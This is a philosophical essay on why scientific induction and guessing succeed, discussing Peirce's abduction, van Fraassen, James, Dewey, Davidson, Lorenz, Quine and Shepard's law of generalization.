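Two people could examine the same emeralds and both expect the next one to be like the rest, though one sorts them by green and the other by grue. Neither has made a mistake in logic, but after *t* at most one of them will be right, and which one depends on the emeralds. So above all, induction needs our kinds to match those in nature, at least in the subject we are studying.

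The match can start out poor and improve. Colour turned out to be a bad character for generalising about swans, and naturalists could have suspected this before they saw a black one. As Peirce pointed out against Mill, they could have learned by induction from other kinds of animal that members of one kind often differ in colour. Similarly, physicists stopped distinguishing wood from metal when they studied gravity. We use the characters that have proved reliable to find out which others are unreliable.

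Besides the right kinds, induction needs some match of capacity, meaning that regularities have to show up within the number of cases we can examine. In the example of the pond with a quadrillion separate laws, we could know every relevant feature and still never see the same case twice. Needing a match of capacity is a much weaker requirement than needing nature to be simple throughout. It also doesn't require emeralds to do anything like inferring, so a match of operation is unnecessary.

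We also don't have to know in advance that we have the right kinds. Someone who generalises about green emeralds will succeed if emeralds stay green, even if they can't answer Goodman. But if they have chosen the wrong kinds, examining more emeralds before *t* won't reveal the mistake.

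## Why do scientists guess right as often as they do?

We can test whether all emeralds are green only after somebody has thought that they might be. Peirce held that coming up with such ideas is a third kind of reasoning, besides deduction and induction. He usually called it *abduction*, and in a Harvard lecture of 1903, *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, he gave its form:

1. We observe a surprising fact, C.
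2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Bellucci and Pietarinen (2020), in *Peirce on the Justification of Abduction*, use the example of an animal with horns, a beard and cloven hoofs that chews the cud. We would expect all these features in a goat, so we suspect that the animal is a goat, though it could be a Siberian ibex. Peirce remarked in 1905 that the conclusion of such an inference is really a proposal to *inquire* whether the hypothesis is true. We then deduce what else would follow from the hypothesis and test a sample of these consequences, and only this testing counts as induction.

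Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the hypothesis already appears in step 2, so somebody must have thought of it before drawing the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Abduction* discusses this difficulty. The schema doesn't explain where hypotheses come from, and it allows very silly ones.

### A million million hypotheses

Peirce asked how a physicist who notices something new in the laboratory knows that the planets aren't responsible, or that the dowager empress of China didn't utter some mystical word a year earlier. Mohammadian, in *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, quotes Peirce's estimate that there are "trillions of trillions" of such hypotheses, of which only one is true. Yet the physicist gets it nearly right after a dozen guesses at most.

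In *Guessing*, an essay of about 1907, Peirce settled for a smaller number. An event might be connected with a million others, and each of these might matter only in combination with some other, which gives about a million million possibilities. At one per second, trying them all would take more than thirty thousand years. His argument is roughly this:

1. The possible explanations of a surprising fact vastly outnumber those that anyone could test.
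2. If scientists guessed at random, they would almost never hit on a true one.
3. They have often hit on true ones after a few tries.
4. So they don't guess at random, and the human mind has some affinity with nature that inclines it towards true hypotheses.

In the terms used earlier, this affinity would be a match of kinds and of capacity, since the ideas that come to us easily would apply to nature. Peirce called it *il lume naturale*, the natural light, a phrase he found in Galileo, according to *Charles S. Peirce and the Light of Nature*. He thought it was weak and that our guesses are wrong more often than right, but not overwhelmingly so.

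Peirce hadn't always believed that the mind is specially adapted to the universe. *Peircean abduction* (Paavola 2005) shows that in 1883 he refused to justify induction or abduction by such an adaptation. He thought this would turn both into deductions with a hidden premise, which is how Mill had treated induction.

### How nature could shape a guess

In 1878 Peirce asked why some ideas come to us more easily than others. He wrote that the inverse-square law is simple only in the sense that our minds grasp it easily. He wondered whether we would ever have discovered this law of the solar system if we had found multiplying two numbers as hard as raising a number to its own power, as in 5⁵ = 3,125.

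Perhaps the world need not work as our minds do for science to be possible, but what we find easy can also change. Multiplying long numbers was laborious until 1614, when John Napier published his logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Kepler used them for his planetary tables.

Peirce thought natural selection might have given animals their ideas of time, space and force, because an animal whose grasp of these failed in a new situation would have trouble catching its food. But he said that this "does not seem sufficient" to explain how accurately the ideas apply to nature, and he suspected "some secret here which remains to be discovered". (How much natural selection can explain is still in dispute.)

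In a public lecture that survives as *MS 475-476 (1903)*, Peirce gave an example of how scientists might come to guess right. He pointed out that straight lines aren't the only family of lines with exactly one line through any two points, so dynamics, rather than this kind of geometry, singles them out. Light travels in straight lines, so our eyes make us notice them, and when we wonder how a body moves if nothing acts on it, a straight line is the natural guess. Peirce thought the guess turns out true because one general law governs both light and moving bodies.

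This idea is attractive because it describes a causal route from a law of nature to a guess about that law, but it covers only half of Newton's first law. Under that law, the body also never slows down. Carts stop when the horse stops pulling, and for about two thousand years most people who considered the matter thought that motion needs something to keep it going. Nature shaped that guess too, through friction, so the fact that nature formed our minds doesn't by itself make our guesses true.

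Peirce also had some experimental evidence. He and Joseph Jastrow changed the pressure on a person's finger by less than one per cent and then changed it back. The person had to say whether the middle pressure was greater or less than the others, even after reporting that they felt no difference. Peirce recalled that people gave nearly a thousand of these supposedly random answers and got about three in five right. With a thousand answers, chance alone would produce a result this good less than once in a billion experiments.

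Peirce concluded that we pick up hints of the truth without knowing where they came from. That seems right, but the hint about the pressure came from something the finger had actually felt. A physicist who never considers the planets as a cause may similarly be drawing on years of half-forgotten experience. Peirce also described how he once identified which of about twenty waiters on a steamer had stolen his watch, though he could give no reason for his choice. He said he could tell many more stories of successful guesses, but we would also need to know about the unsuccessful ones to judge how often such guesses are right.

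### Cause and reason

In a 1905 letter quoted by Bellucci and Pietarinen, Peirce distinguished the *cause* of abduction's validity from the *reason* for trusting it. The cause is that the mind developed under nature's influence and so tends towards the truth. The reason, which he called "the reason of despair", is that deduction and induction can't start a new idea, so we must either rely on abduction or give up hope of learning anything beyond what we perceive.

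Peirce compared this to whist, where a player is sometimes right to act on a "hopeful hypothesis". If I can win only when my partner holds the ace, I should play as if my partner holds it, even if someone else does. Reichenbach's doctor, with only one operation to try, was in the same position. So despair gives us a reason to keep guessing, but no evidence that we guess well. Peirce sometimes wrote as though we had to *believe* in the affinity to reason at all, but hoping for it seems to be enough.

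That leaves the record of past guesses as the evidence for the affinity. K. T. Fann objected in 1970 that using the affinity to justify abduction is circular, because we infer the affinity itself by abduction. Scientists' success is surprising, but it would be a matter of course if there were an affinity between mind and nature, so we suspect that there is one. Peirce himself had warned in 1910 that the argument from scientists' success might beg the question.

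Bellucci and Pietarinen reply that the argument is circular, but not viciously. Peirce thought that none of the three kinds of reasoning reduces to the others, so any direct justification of abduction has to be abductive. But abduction only proposes a hypothesis, so the affinity must be tested like any other hypothesis. We test it by checking, one by one, how well past abductions have held up.

This is a good answer to Fann, because the test could have gone against Peirce. It does rely on induction, and so on whatever justifies induction. It also needs a fair sample, as Peirce insisted in his example of drawing beans from a bag, and histories of science don't provide one. They give more space to Galileo's law of falling bodies than to his theory that the Earth's motion causes the tides. Kepler believed for most of his life that the five regular solids, nested inside one another, explain the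 spacing of the planets. A fair sample would include these wrong guesses and those of many alchemists.

Even so, premise 3 would probably still hold. If only one guess in ten thousand had been true, scientists would still have done far better than someone picking blindly from a million million possible guesses. The record is good evidence that they don't guess at random. But we would expect much the same record if scientists had no special affinity with nature and had simply learned from earlier successes.

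### The best of a bad lot

Many philosophers since Peirce have thought that abduction can do more than suggest a hypothesis to test. They think that if one theory explains the evidence better than its rivals, we may infer that it is probably true. Bas van Fraassen objected in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that we can compare only the theories somebody has thought of, and the best of these may be "the best of a bad lot". To believe the best one, we would have to assume that we are privileged guessers, meaning that the true theory is probably already among those we have thought of.

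Mohammadian describes an episode in which scientists' candidate explanations did not include the true one. In 1964 and 1965 the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson kept finding a faint noise in their antenna, even when they pointed it at dark sky. They suspected New York City, pigeons that had nested in the antenna, and a recent nuclear test. Even the best of these explanations was wrong, because the noise was radiation left over from the Big Bang. They heard about that possibility only through a casual conversation about work by Robert Dicke's group.

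Van Fraassen and Peirce agree that possible theories vastly outnumber the ones we consider. Peirce adds that we have found some true ones, and infers that we have an affinity with nature. Van Fraassen sees no good reason to believe in this affinity, so he denies that we are entitled to call our best theories true. He does accept that many of them get observable things right, and Peirce could ask how we found those. Van Fraassen answers that scientists discarded the theories that got observable things wrong. This explains why the surviving theories work, but not why scientists had to discard so few before finding them.

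In "Is the Best Good Enough?" (1993), Peter Lipton tried to turn the bad-lot argument against itself. People who use the argument usually grant that scientists can at least rank the theories they have by how likely each is to be true. But to do this, scientists rely on background theories about, for instance, how their instruments work and what else could have produced a result. Lipton argued that the ranking wouldn't be reliable if those background theories were mostly false. Each of them was once the best of its own lot, so anyone who trusts the ranking must admit that earlier lots often contained something close to the truth.

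The weak point in the argument is the claim that ranking theories reliably requires true background theories. Physicists who believed in the ether could still grind lenses and measure angles well enough to choose between theories of light. A background theory only has to be right about what we use it for. Lipton might call that approximate truth, but van Fraassen can say it is only success with what we observe.

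Kyle Stanford collected evidence of bad lots in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). In 1868 Darwin suggested that every part of the body throws off tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and grow into similar parts in the offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously conceived of the possibility that parent and child are alike because both grew from the same hereditary material, as Francis Galton soon proposed. Later August Weismann held that different cells of a growing embryo receive different portions of the hereditary material. According to Stanford, Weismann overlooked the possibility that every cell keeps all of the material and different cells use different parts of it. The overlooked theories would have fitted the evidence of the time about as well, and Stanford infers that we are probably overlooking rivals to our own fundamental theories.

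These cases give us good reason not to assume that the true theory is already among those scientists have considered. But Peirce claimed only that we reach it after relatively few guesses. Biologists got from Darwin's particles to the structure of DNA in eighty-five years, after trying far fewer than a million million theories.

### Guesses that build on other guesses

A well-chosen test can eliminate many hypotheses at once, whereas the counting argument makes inquiry look like a series of separate guesses, each very unlikely to be right. In the game of twenty questions, which Peirce used as a model of inquiry, each answer can halve the possibilities. Twenty questions are enough to pick out one thing from 2²⁰, or about a million, and forty are enough for 2⁴⁰, or just over a million million. Similarly, a physicist who gets the same result in March and in September casts doubt on a great many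 hypotheses about the planets at once. This works only if we sort hypotheses in a way that suits the facts, so some match between our kinds and the world's is still necessary, but we don't need a gift for picking the right hypothesis out of a million million.

Guesses can also start from earlier successes. Newton could get the inverse-square law from two earlier results instead of choosing it from all the laws he could imagine. Kepler had found that the square of a planet's year, T², is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun, r³. Christiaan Huygens had shown that a body moving in a circle must accelerate inwards in proportion to r/T². If we treat the orbits as circles and replace T² with r³, the acceleration is proportional to r/r³, or 1/r². Edmond Halley reached the law this way in 1684, before he learned of Newton's work on it. Kepler's rule had been much harder to find,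 and he had looked for a rule of that sort for more than twenty years.

Peirce allowed for this in his 1903 lecture, where he said that the natural light helps us with the most general laws but helps less with special ones, such as those of electricity, where we rely largely on analogies with known laws instead. As Mohammadian points out, he had also said in 1898 that instinct stops giving clear answers as we go deeper below the surface of nature. Physicists then pictured molecules as something like billiard balls, and he thought this analogy had already taught them nearly all it could, a view that quantum mechanics soon confirmed.

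The history of science gives us little reason to believe in an instinct for laws like Newton's. An affinity between mind and world seems necessary mainly at the beginning, when there are no earlier successes to build on. People had to notice useful similarities and have some rough idea of space, force and one another's intentions. Tests and analogies could explain much of the later success.

But analogies work only if nature's laws resemble one another. In 1767 Joseph Priestley learned that a small charged object feels no electric force inside an electrified metal cup. Newton had proved that a hollow shell exerts no gravity on objects inside it, because gravity follows the inverse-square law, so Priestley guessed that electricity follows it too. Whatever his talent for guessing, he was right only because the two forces happen to obey the same law.

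## Can inquiry succeed without a prior harmony?

Analogies like Priestley's must start from earlier ideas. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer thought that nature stamps our most basic ideas on our brains over many generations. The American psychologist and philosopher William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), quoted Spencer's theory at length and called it "brilliant and seductive". He then used the last chapter to argue that the theory can't explain science.

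### Imprints and variations

Spencer's law was that the more often two things have gone together in experience, the more firmly the mind connects them. He thought parents pass some of these connections on to their children through the nervous system, so that they build up over generations. He argued that because every animal has experienced things arranged in space and time at every waking moment, the corresponding connections in the mind have become unbreakable. On this view, Kant was right that a baby's mind already has forms of space and time, but these forms come from what its ancestors experienced.

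If Spencer was right, the mind matches nature in structure because nature made the mind a copy of itself. But his theory requires children to inherit what their parents have learned. James saw no good evidence that they do, and biologists now reject the idea in the form Spencer needed. James also had an objection that doesn't depend on heredity.

James distinguished two ways in which things can affect a mind. A bell can make our ears ring, and so can a dose of quinine, but only the bell's ringing teaches us anything about its cause. James said that experience comes in by the front door, and that influences like the quinine come in by the back. He agreed that we owe a great deal to the front door, including our knowledge that fire burns and that fish die out of water. He even allowed that the arrangement of things in space and time stamps copies of itself on us. But he thought that scientific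 ideas come in by the back door, as do a gift for music and a tendency to seasickness.

James's reason was that scientists don't keep to the order in which we experience things. They separate things we always find together and join things we never do. Newton, for example, grouped falling apples with the Moon and ignored the apple's colour. The laws of motion are especially hard for Spencer to explain, because nobody has ever seen a body with no forces acting on it. By Spencer's law, we should therefore have no tendency to connect such a body with steady motion in a straight line. James pointed out that scientists find relations like this by ignoring conditions that are always present. They often think of the relation first, then build the apparatus that gives them the experiences to test it.

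James also imagined a hundred beings who have all had the same sensations, but in a different order for each being. Left alone with their memories, they would all put grey between black and white, and orange between red and yellow. If the order of experience fixed the order of their ideas, they would disagree. James thought that logic and mathematics grow out of comparisons like these.

William James concluded that every scientific conception starts as a "spontaneous variation" in someone's brain, much as a joke does. He guessed that a thousand perish for each one that proves useful. Testing explains why scientists kept the useful one, but not why anybody thought of it.

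On this view nobody arranged for our ideas to fit nature, and most of them don't. But James had to take for granted that nature can be translated into scientific terms. He observed that it lends itself to this fairly easily, and much less easily to translation into ethical terms, and he found it strange that such abstract ideas should apply to experience at all. Science can succeed if scientists fail a thousand times for each success, but not if they fail a million million times, which is why Peirce thought we must have some affinity with nature. Inquiry might also succeed because a wrong idea can be close enough to improve, as Kepler's off-centre circle was, but that too requires nature to be of a kind that rough ideas can approximately fit.

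### Theories that survive

Van Fraassen gave a newer version of this account in *The Scientific Image* (1980). St Augustine had said that a mouse runs from a cat because it perceives that the cat is its enemy. Van Fraassen replied that a Darwinian needn't suppose that the mouse's thoughts reflect the order of nature, since species that couldn't cope with their enemies have died out. Theories face fierce competition too, and the survivors are "the ones which in fact latched on to actual regularities in nature". So we can explain why our theories succeed without supposing that they are true.

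*On the Darwinian explanation of the success of science* (2006) discusses a 1985 reply by James Robert Brown. Brown granted that selection explains why our theories organise so many known facts, and why they do this better than earlier ones. He denied that it explains why they also make correct new predictions.

Suppose we want to predict the winners of ten football matches, none of which can end in a draw. There are 1,024 possible lists of winners. If we give each list to a different person, exactly one of them will be right every time. We dismiss people as they make mistakes, and this rule fully explains why the person who remains has a perfect record. But it gives us no reason to trust that person about the eleventh match. Lipton had a similar example of a club that admits only people with red hair. The admission rule explains why all the members have red hair, but to explain why a particular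 member does, we would have to look at that person's genes. Realists say that a successful theory's truth, or something close to it, explains its success as genes explain a member's red hair.

K. Brad Wray, who has developed van Fraassen's idea further than anyone, has two answers. The first, described in *Grounding the Selectionist Explanation for the Success of Science*, is that he wants to explain why we have successful theories at all, not why a given theory succeeds. That is fair, though it leaves the realist's question unanswered. The second is that we aren't surprised when a species that has survived so far keeps surviving, unless its environment changes or new competitors arrive.

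I think this comparison helps the realist. We expect mice to go on running from cats because they inherit the tendency and cats haven't changed. We have no such reason to expect the person with the perfect record in football to go on succeeding. If we have one for theories, it must be because they have latched on to regularities, as van Fraassen said, and those regularities continue. A theory can do this without being right about unobservable things, as Fresnel's did despite positing an ether. But it has to match the structure of what we observe, and selection can't supply lasting regularities if nature has none.

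Philosophers also disagree about what selects scientific theories. *Grounding the Selectionist Explanation* interprets Wray as holding that scientists' interests and shared standards ultimately decide which theories count as successful. It objects that science would then be as faddish as art, and argues that scientific standards are much steadier than art's because scientists insist on testing theories against the physical world. Whether or not this is fair to Wray, it seems right about science, since the timing of eclipses doesn't depend on astronomers' interest in them.

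### Dewey's participant

James and van Fraassen both asked how our ideas come to fit a world that was already there. John Dewey thought this question rests on a mistake about knowing. In *The Naturalization of Intelligence*, a chapter of *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), he blamed the *spectator theory of knowledge*, according to which we know a thing by grasping it as it already is, without changing it. On that theory, doing an experiment is like travelling to Athens to see the Parthenon, which gives the traveller a better view but doesn't change the building. Our thoughts then have to be faithful to reality, as a photograph is to its original. Dewey said that since Newton people had judged nature's intelligibility by Spinoza's standard that ideas and things must have the same order, though they usually didn't admit it.

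In Dewey's own account, the knower takes part in events. We start with a problem, do something about it, and have knowledge when the result settles the problem. His example is a doctor, who needs general principles of physiology to decide what to look for in a particular patient, not to show that the patient is a perfect specimen of them. Dewey thought all laws of nature are instruments of this sort, which we use to calculate how likely we are to observe something.

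Dewey thought that nature is "neither rational nor irrational" apart from the use we make of it in knowing. To illustrate, he recalls the child who was surprised that great cities always have rivers conveniently near them. Rivers have no natural tendency to be near cities or away from them; people built the cities near the rivers. Dewey did call nature intelligible, but he meant literally that it is *able* to be understood. That ability becomes actual only when people do something, such as carrying out experiments, that brings out an order they can use.

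Part of the fit between science and nature arises because people choose problems that their methods can handle. Dewey remarked that we know some things about distant stars more exactly than we know human affairs, but that astronomers don't even try to find out most of what there is to know about a star. However, the world limits which choices can succeed, just as nobody can found a river port in a desert. Some operations succeed and others fail, presumably because things already have a character of their own.

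Dewey agreed that any instrument, whether a fountain pen or an aeroplane, must "take account of what exists". But he said this is quite different from literal conformity, because an instrument adapts what exists to a purpose. A wing, for example, has to suit the air but is nothing like air. He also did not think laws are arbitrary, since the way existing things interact determines the content of those laws.

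That is a good answer to someone who thinks knowledge has to be a copy, but it doesn't rule out every kind of match. An engineer's equation for the lift on a wing still has to satisfy Hertz's condition, so its results must agree with what the air does. Dewey himself said that laws express relations stable enough to forecast from. He therefore still needs some match of structure, and enough match of capacity for us to find it. He can deny only that the match existed before we began, since we bring it about by altering our instruments until they work.

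### What Heisenberg's principle shows

Dewey thought that physicists had just refuted the spectator theory themselves. In 1927 Werner Heisenberg had argued that we can't fix both the position and the momentum of a particle exactly. (Momentum is mass times velocity.) In its modern form the principle is:

Δx · Δp ≥ ħ/2

where Δx is the spread in the particle's position, Δp is the spread in its momentum, and ħ is a very small constant. If an electron's position is uncertain by the width of an atom, its velocity is uncertain by nearly 600 kilometres a second. For a marble the effect is far too small to notice.

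Dewey explained this by pointing out that we can't see an electron unless at least one particle of light hits it. The light knocks the electron off course, and we can't measure the knock in the same observation. He inferred that observing helps to produce what we observe, and called the principle "the final step in the dislodgment of the old spectator theory". In his view, the physical conditions of observation disturb the electron, not our minds. He thought this left philosophers with two options. Either we are trying to know things as they were before we observed them, in which case knowing defeats its own purpose, or what we know must be the consequences of what we do.

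The physics doesn't support Dewey as firmly as he believed. Heisenberg also used the collision picture, but the formula doesn't depend on it. Physicists can prepare many electrons in the same way, then measure only the position of some and only the momentum of others. The spreads still obey the formula, although nobody has measured any electron twice, so the limit doesn't come from one measurement disturbing another. Dewey also said that the indeterminacy is intrinsic. Many physicists would agree, but others still dispute this. David Bohm's 1952 theory makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, but in it particles always have exact positions. A defender of the spectator theory could accept Bohm's version.

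Dewey's two options also leave something out, because we can change a thing and still learn what it was like before. To find out how much gold is in a ring, an assayer may scrape off a little metal and dissolve it in acid. The test destroys the sample, but the assayer learns about the ring. The conclusion is about the metal as it was before anyone touched it, even though, as Dewey could point out, we check it by its consequences, for instance by testing a second scraping.

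### Could all our concepts be wrong?

Even if we improve our ideas one at a time, one might worry that our concepts as a whole are a bad way of dividing up the world, and that other creatures have a completely different set. Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we can't make sense of this:

1. If some creatures had a completely different scheme of concepts, we couldn't translate their language at all.
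2. Their language would count as a scheme only if it organised the world (or experience), or else fitted it.
3. Nobody can organise a wardrobe except by arranging the things in it. A language that organises the world must likewise pick out things in the world. To make sense of this we have to suppose that they are things we could pick out too, and then we could translate some of the language.
4. To fit all the evidence there could ever be is simply to be true.
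5. So a completely different scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".
6. But we have no grasp of truth apart from translation.
7. So we can't make sense of a completely different scheme.

For step 6, Davidson relied on a test that the logician Alfred Tarski had proposed for theories of truth. A theory of truth for German, stated in English, has to imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Here "snow is white" translates the German sentence. If we couldn't translate a language, we couldn't write any sentence of this form for it.

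Davidson then considered schemes that differ only in part. Ketches and yawls are two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion, who has good eyesight, says "Look at that handsome yawl". You would probably conclude that your companion uses the word differently, not that they have misjudged the position of the mast. Davidson thought we can work out what people mean only if we assume that they are right about most things. He called this *charity* and said that we have no choice about it. So we could never be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs are radically different from ours. Davidson wanted to give up the idea that a scheme stands between us and the world, and so to restore our "unmediated touch with the familiar objects". He therefore didn't conclude that everybody shares one scheme.

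Charity by itself leads only to agreement, because we count other people right by our own standards, and everybody might be making the same mistakes. Davidson later argued that what our simplest beliefs are about depends on what normally causes them, so most of them must be true. Even if he was right, these would be beliefs about everyday things such as boats and bread, and we could have them without knowing any physics.

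The argument also doesn't solve Goodman's problem. We can translate "grue", and someone who thinks in terms of it agrees with us about every emerald examined so far. So Davidson may have shown that minds and the world can't be completely at odds, but a mind can be far less alien than that and still sort things into the wrong kinds for induction.

Richard Rorty drew a more sweeping conclusion in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty*, he thought that theorists of knowledge were committed to a picture in which the mind's structure works on what experience supplies to produce representations, which mirror reality when things go well. Rorty used arguments by Davidson, Quine and Wilfrid Sellars to weaken the influence of this picture. He thought that without it, we can stop asking whether our representations mirror reality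 accurately, and treat justifying a belief as a matter of defending it to one another.

Rorty may be right that nobody can step outside all their beliefs to compare them with the world. But we don't have to think of the mind as a mirror to ask why predictions come true. Astronomers might defend their predicted date for an eclipse to everyone's satisfaction and then see no eclipse. Davidson insisted that he was keeping objective truth.

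### Truths we could never conceive

Thomas Nagel thought that Davidson had made the world depend on us. He argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that if our language can express every truth, then nothing can exist that we could never conceive. He found this "crazily self-important", given how small a part of the universe we are. There could be people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never grasp much of what we understand. There could also be beings as far above us as we are above them, who might know truths we could never conceive.

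Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, objects that this only explains why Nagel's view is intuitive. Nagel never discusses the argument from Tarski, which was Davidson's reason for rejecting such intuitions. The complaint is fair, but I think Nagel's example can answer it. His nine-year-olds could apply Tarski's test too, and they would find that they could state truth conditions only for sentences they could translate, but they would be wrong to infer that there were no other truths.

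Edward also argues that Davidson needn't accept the view that Nagel attributes to him. In one example, a child who knows how to play chess sees a player resign because the opponent could force checkmate in four moves. The players explain how and demonstrate it on the board, but the child can't follow, and tests show that the child never will. Yet the explanation contains only words that the child knows, such as "king" and "move". In the same way, superior beings might state a truth in English that no human could understand. Davidson could then say that our language can express every truth and still admit that there are some we can't understand.

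This would clear Davidson of Nagel's charge, but his argument would then not establish a match of capacity. A globular cluster is like the chess game, since we know the law and have all the words but still can't follow the stars' motions. It is also unclear what counts as our language. In 1600 nobody could have described an electric field or curved space in English, and physicists later had to add the vocabulary. If our language includes anything that anyone might ever add to it, the claim that it can express every truth rules out very little. If it includes only what human beings could learn to use, the claim is much more interesting, but Davidson would need more than Tarski's test to support it.

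## Has evolution fitted our minds to the world?

Human beings are animals, so natural selection may explain why our minds work as well as they do and where they fail. Hume called our trust in experience an instinct but couldn't explain how we came by it. Spencer had an explanation, but it required children to inherit what their parents had learned. In 1941 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz, in *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology*, gave an explanation that didn't require such inheritance.

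### The hoof and the steppe

Lorenz agreed with Kant that each of us has forms of thought, such as space and causality, before having any experience. But he took them to be the work of an organ, the brain, and thought they fit the world because they evolved to, as other organs did. A horse's hoof suits the steppe before the foal stands on it, and a fish's fin suits water before the egg hatches. On this view, Kant was wrong to think that our understanding prescribes laws to nature, because it is adapted to nature as a fin is adapted to water.

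A common summary of this view, that the species learned what the individual knows a priori, is slightly misleading, because Lorenz denied that the fit comes from any "species experience". Fins came to suit water because fish whose fins happened to suit it left more young, not because fish learned about water and passed on what they learned.

Kant objected that if something merely implanted our concepts in us, we could say only that we can't think otherwise, not that things have to be so. Lorenz accepted this. He described our forms of thought as inherited "working hypotheses" that are good enough for survival. He expected them to fail elsewhere and thought they already had in atomic physics, where even causality and substance don't apply neatly.

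A fin suits water without resembling it, so comparing our concepts to fins explains only why the concepts are useful. Lorenz wanted to show that they also give us a simplified picture of the world, which he compared to a flower in cross-stitch. The stitched flower is made of little squares because of the cloth, but a square that sticks out from the edge still corresponds to something in the real flower.

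Lorenz's evidence came from comparing animals. A water shrew in a new place creeps about, sniffing and feeling with its whiskers, until it knows a path by heart and can run along it fast. If the path bends back on itself, two points that are far apart along it may lie side by side. The shrew doesn't know this, and takes the long way round unless it happens on the short cut. A sewer rat soon finds the short cut. So the shrew's knowledge matches the order of turns along the path, while the rat's also matches which places are close together. Lorenz thought that when different species cope with the same surroundings by different means, they are like independent witnesses who agree.

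This is good evidence that there is a real layout that all these animals have to deal with. We can tell what the shrew misses because we can survey the ground ourselves, but we know of no animal that could tell us what *we* miss. Lorenz answered that we can still learn that we have limits. If every weaker microscope blurs the finest details, we should expect the strongest one to blur some too.

### A sense of what is alike

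In "Natural Kinds" (1969), the American philosopher W. V. Quine applied the same idea to induction. A creature can learn from experience only if it already treats some things as more alike than others. Quine thought that we are born with such a sense of similarity, and asked why it should match the groupings in nature that matter for prediction. He found some encouragement in Darwin. If the sense is hereditary, natural selection will favour the versions that lead to successful inductions, since creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before reproducing.

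This explains why we are good at noticing the similarities that matter, which Hume had left unexplained. But Quine thought the agreement was only rough. According to *Naturalizing Kinds* (Khalidi 2013), he held that colour is very important in our inborn sense of similarity but "undistinguished in cosmic circles". Colour helps us find ripe fruit but is of little use in classifying stars or salts by what they do.

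Science therefore replaces the inborn standard of similarity. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo because the two have a more recent common ancestor. Quine expected chemistry to define likeness by molecules, and biology to define it by ancestry or genes. He described this as a move away from "the immediate, subjective, animal sense of similarity" (reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). In Khalidi's example, biologists first grouped vertebrates by their backbones, later decided that common descent mattered more, and now include some animals that have no vertebrae.

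On Quine's view, the kinds we sort things into match the kinds in nature partly because natural selection gave us an initial sense of similarity, and partly because science corrects it.

But selection can't solve Goodman's problem. An ancestor who expected emeralds to be grue would have done as well as one who expected them to be green, because both would have died before the date when the two expectations first differ. Selection may have removed creatures whose expectations switched at dates that have already passed. But to conclude from this that our own expectations won't switch wrongly tomorrow, we have to generalise from those past cases, which is itself induction. Quine knew this and didn't offer Darwin's theory as a justification of induction.

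### How far one case carries

The psychologist Roger Shepard looked for a law that describes how any creature generalises. Suppose a bird eats a worm and finds it good. The next worm looks slightly different. How likely is the bird to treat it in the same way? In 1987 Shepard proposed that the tendency to generalise falls off exponentially:

g(d) = e^(−d)

Here *d* is the distance between the two things in a "psychological space", where things that a creature finds similar lie close together. The tendency falls to about 37 per cent of its full strength at one unit of distance, 14 per cent at two and 5 per cent at three. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017) describes the law as meant to apply to "any intelligent agent, anywhere in the universe".

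To test such a law, we need to measure the distances. Shepard started from how often people or animals confuse two things, or how similar people judge them to be. A computer then arranges the things as points, with more similar pairs closer together. The method uses only the order of the similarities, so the curve relating similarity to distance could have had many shapes. According to *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, it was close to exponential for speech sounds, for the sizes of circles, and for colours in both people and pigeons. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* found a similar pattern when bees searched at different distances and directions from a landmark.

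These were small sets of simple things. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) used 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables, and analysed 605,019 judgements. Some people rated how similar two pictures were. Others judged how likely the second animal was to have a made-up enzyme if the first one had it. Exponential curves fitted well, with an average correlation of 0.96 after a correction for noise. The two kinds of judgement agreed less well with each other, correlating at 0.71 for animals and 0.36 for vegetables. People may have relied on what they knew about vegetables as well as on the pictures, though some of the difference could be noise.

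Shepard thought that the law was universal because of the problem that every creature faces. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, explain that the creature assumes that the first thing belongs to a region of things with the same consequence, but doesn't know where the region lies or how big it is. For example, suppose that good worms come in some range of lengths, which may be 2, 4 or 8 millimetres wide, and that the bird has no idea where in the range its first worm fell. If the range is 4 millimetres wide, there is a three-quarters chance that it also includes a worm one millimetre longer. Averaging over the three widths gives these chances:

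| Extra length of the new worm | Chance that it is in the range |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0.71 |
| 2 mm | 0.42 |
| 4 mm | 0.17 |
| 6 mm | 0.08 |

The chance drops steeply at first and then more gradually. If we allow every width and choose suitable probabilities for them, the curve is exactly exponential. Shepard found that many other choices give a nearly exponential curve.

In *The Price equation program*, Frank (2018) argues instead that the exponential form follows simply from the fact that a reasonable scale of perception has no special starting point. If we add the same amount *a* to every distance, an exponential curve keeps its shape, because e^(−(d+a)) is e^(−d) multiplied by a constant. If Frank is right, we don't need regions of good worms to explain the law, and the law tells us even less about whether minds fit their surroundings.

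On either explanation, the law describes how quickly a creature's confidence falls with distance, but it doesn't determine which things are close together. A creature that saw grue things as alike could obey Shepard's law perfectly and still starve. Shepard thought that selection also shapes the space, so that things with the same importance for survival, such as edible plants or predators, usually lie near one another. This is Quine's hypothesis, and it needs evidence beyond the evidence for the law.

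### A ball leaves a curved tube

Selection can act only on differences that affected our ancestors' survival or reproduction. If you walk forward at one metre per second along a train moving at thirty, you would expect your speed over the ground to be thirty-one. According to Einstein's theory, it is about a hundred-trillionth of a metre per second lower. Allowing for this difference never helped anyone survive or reproduce. Neither did knowing how single atoms behave, because our ancestors met atoms only in enormous numbers.

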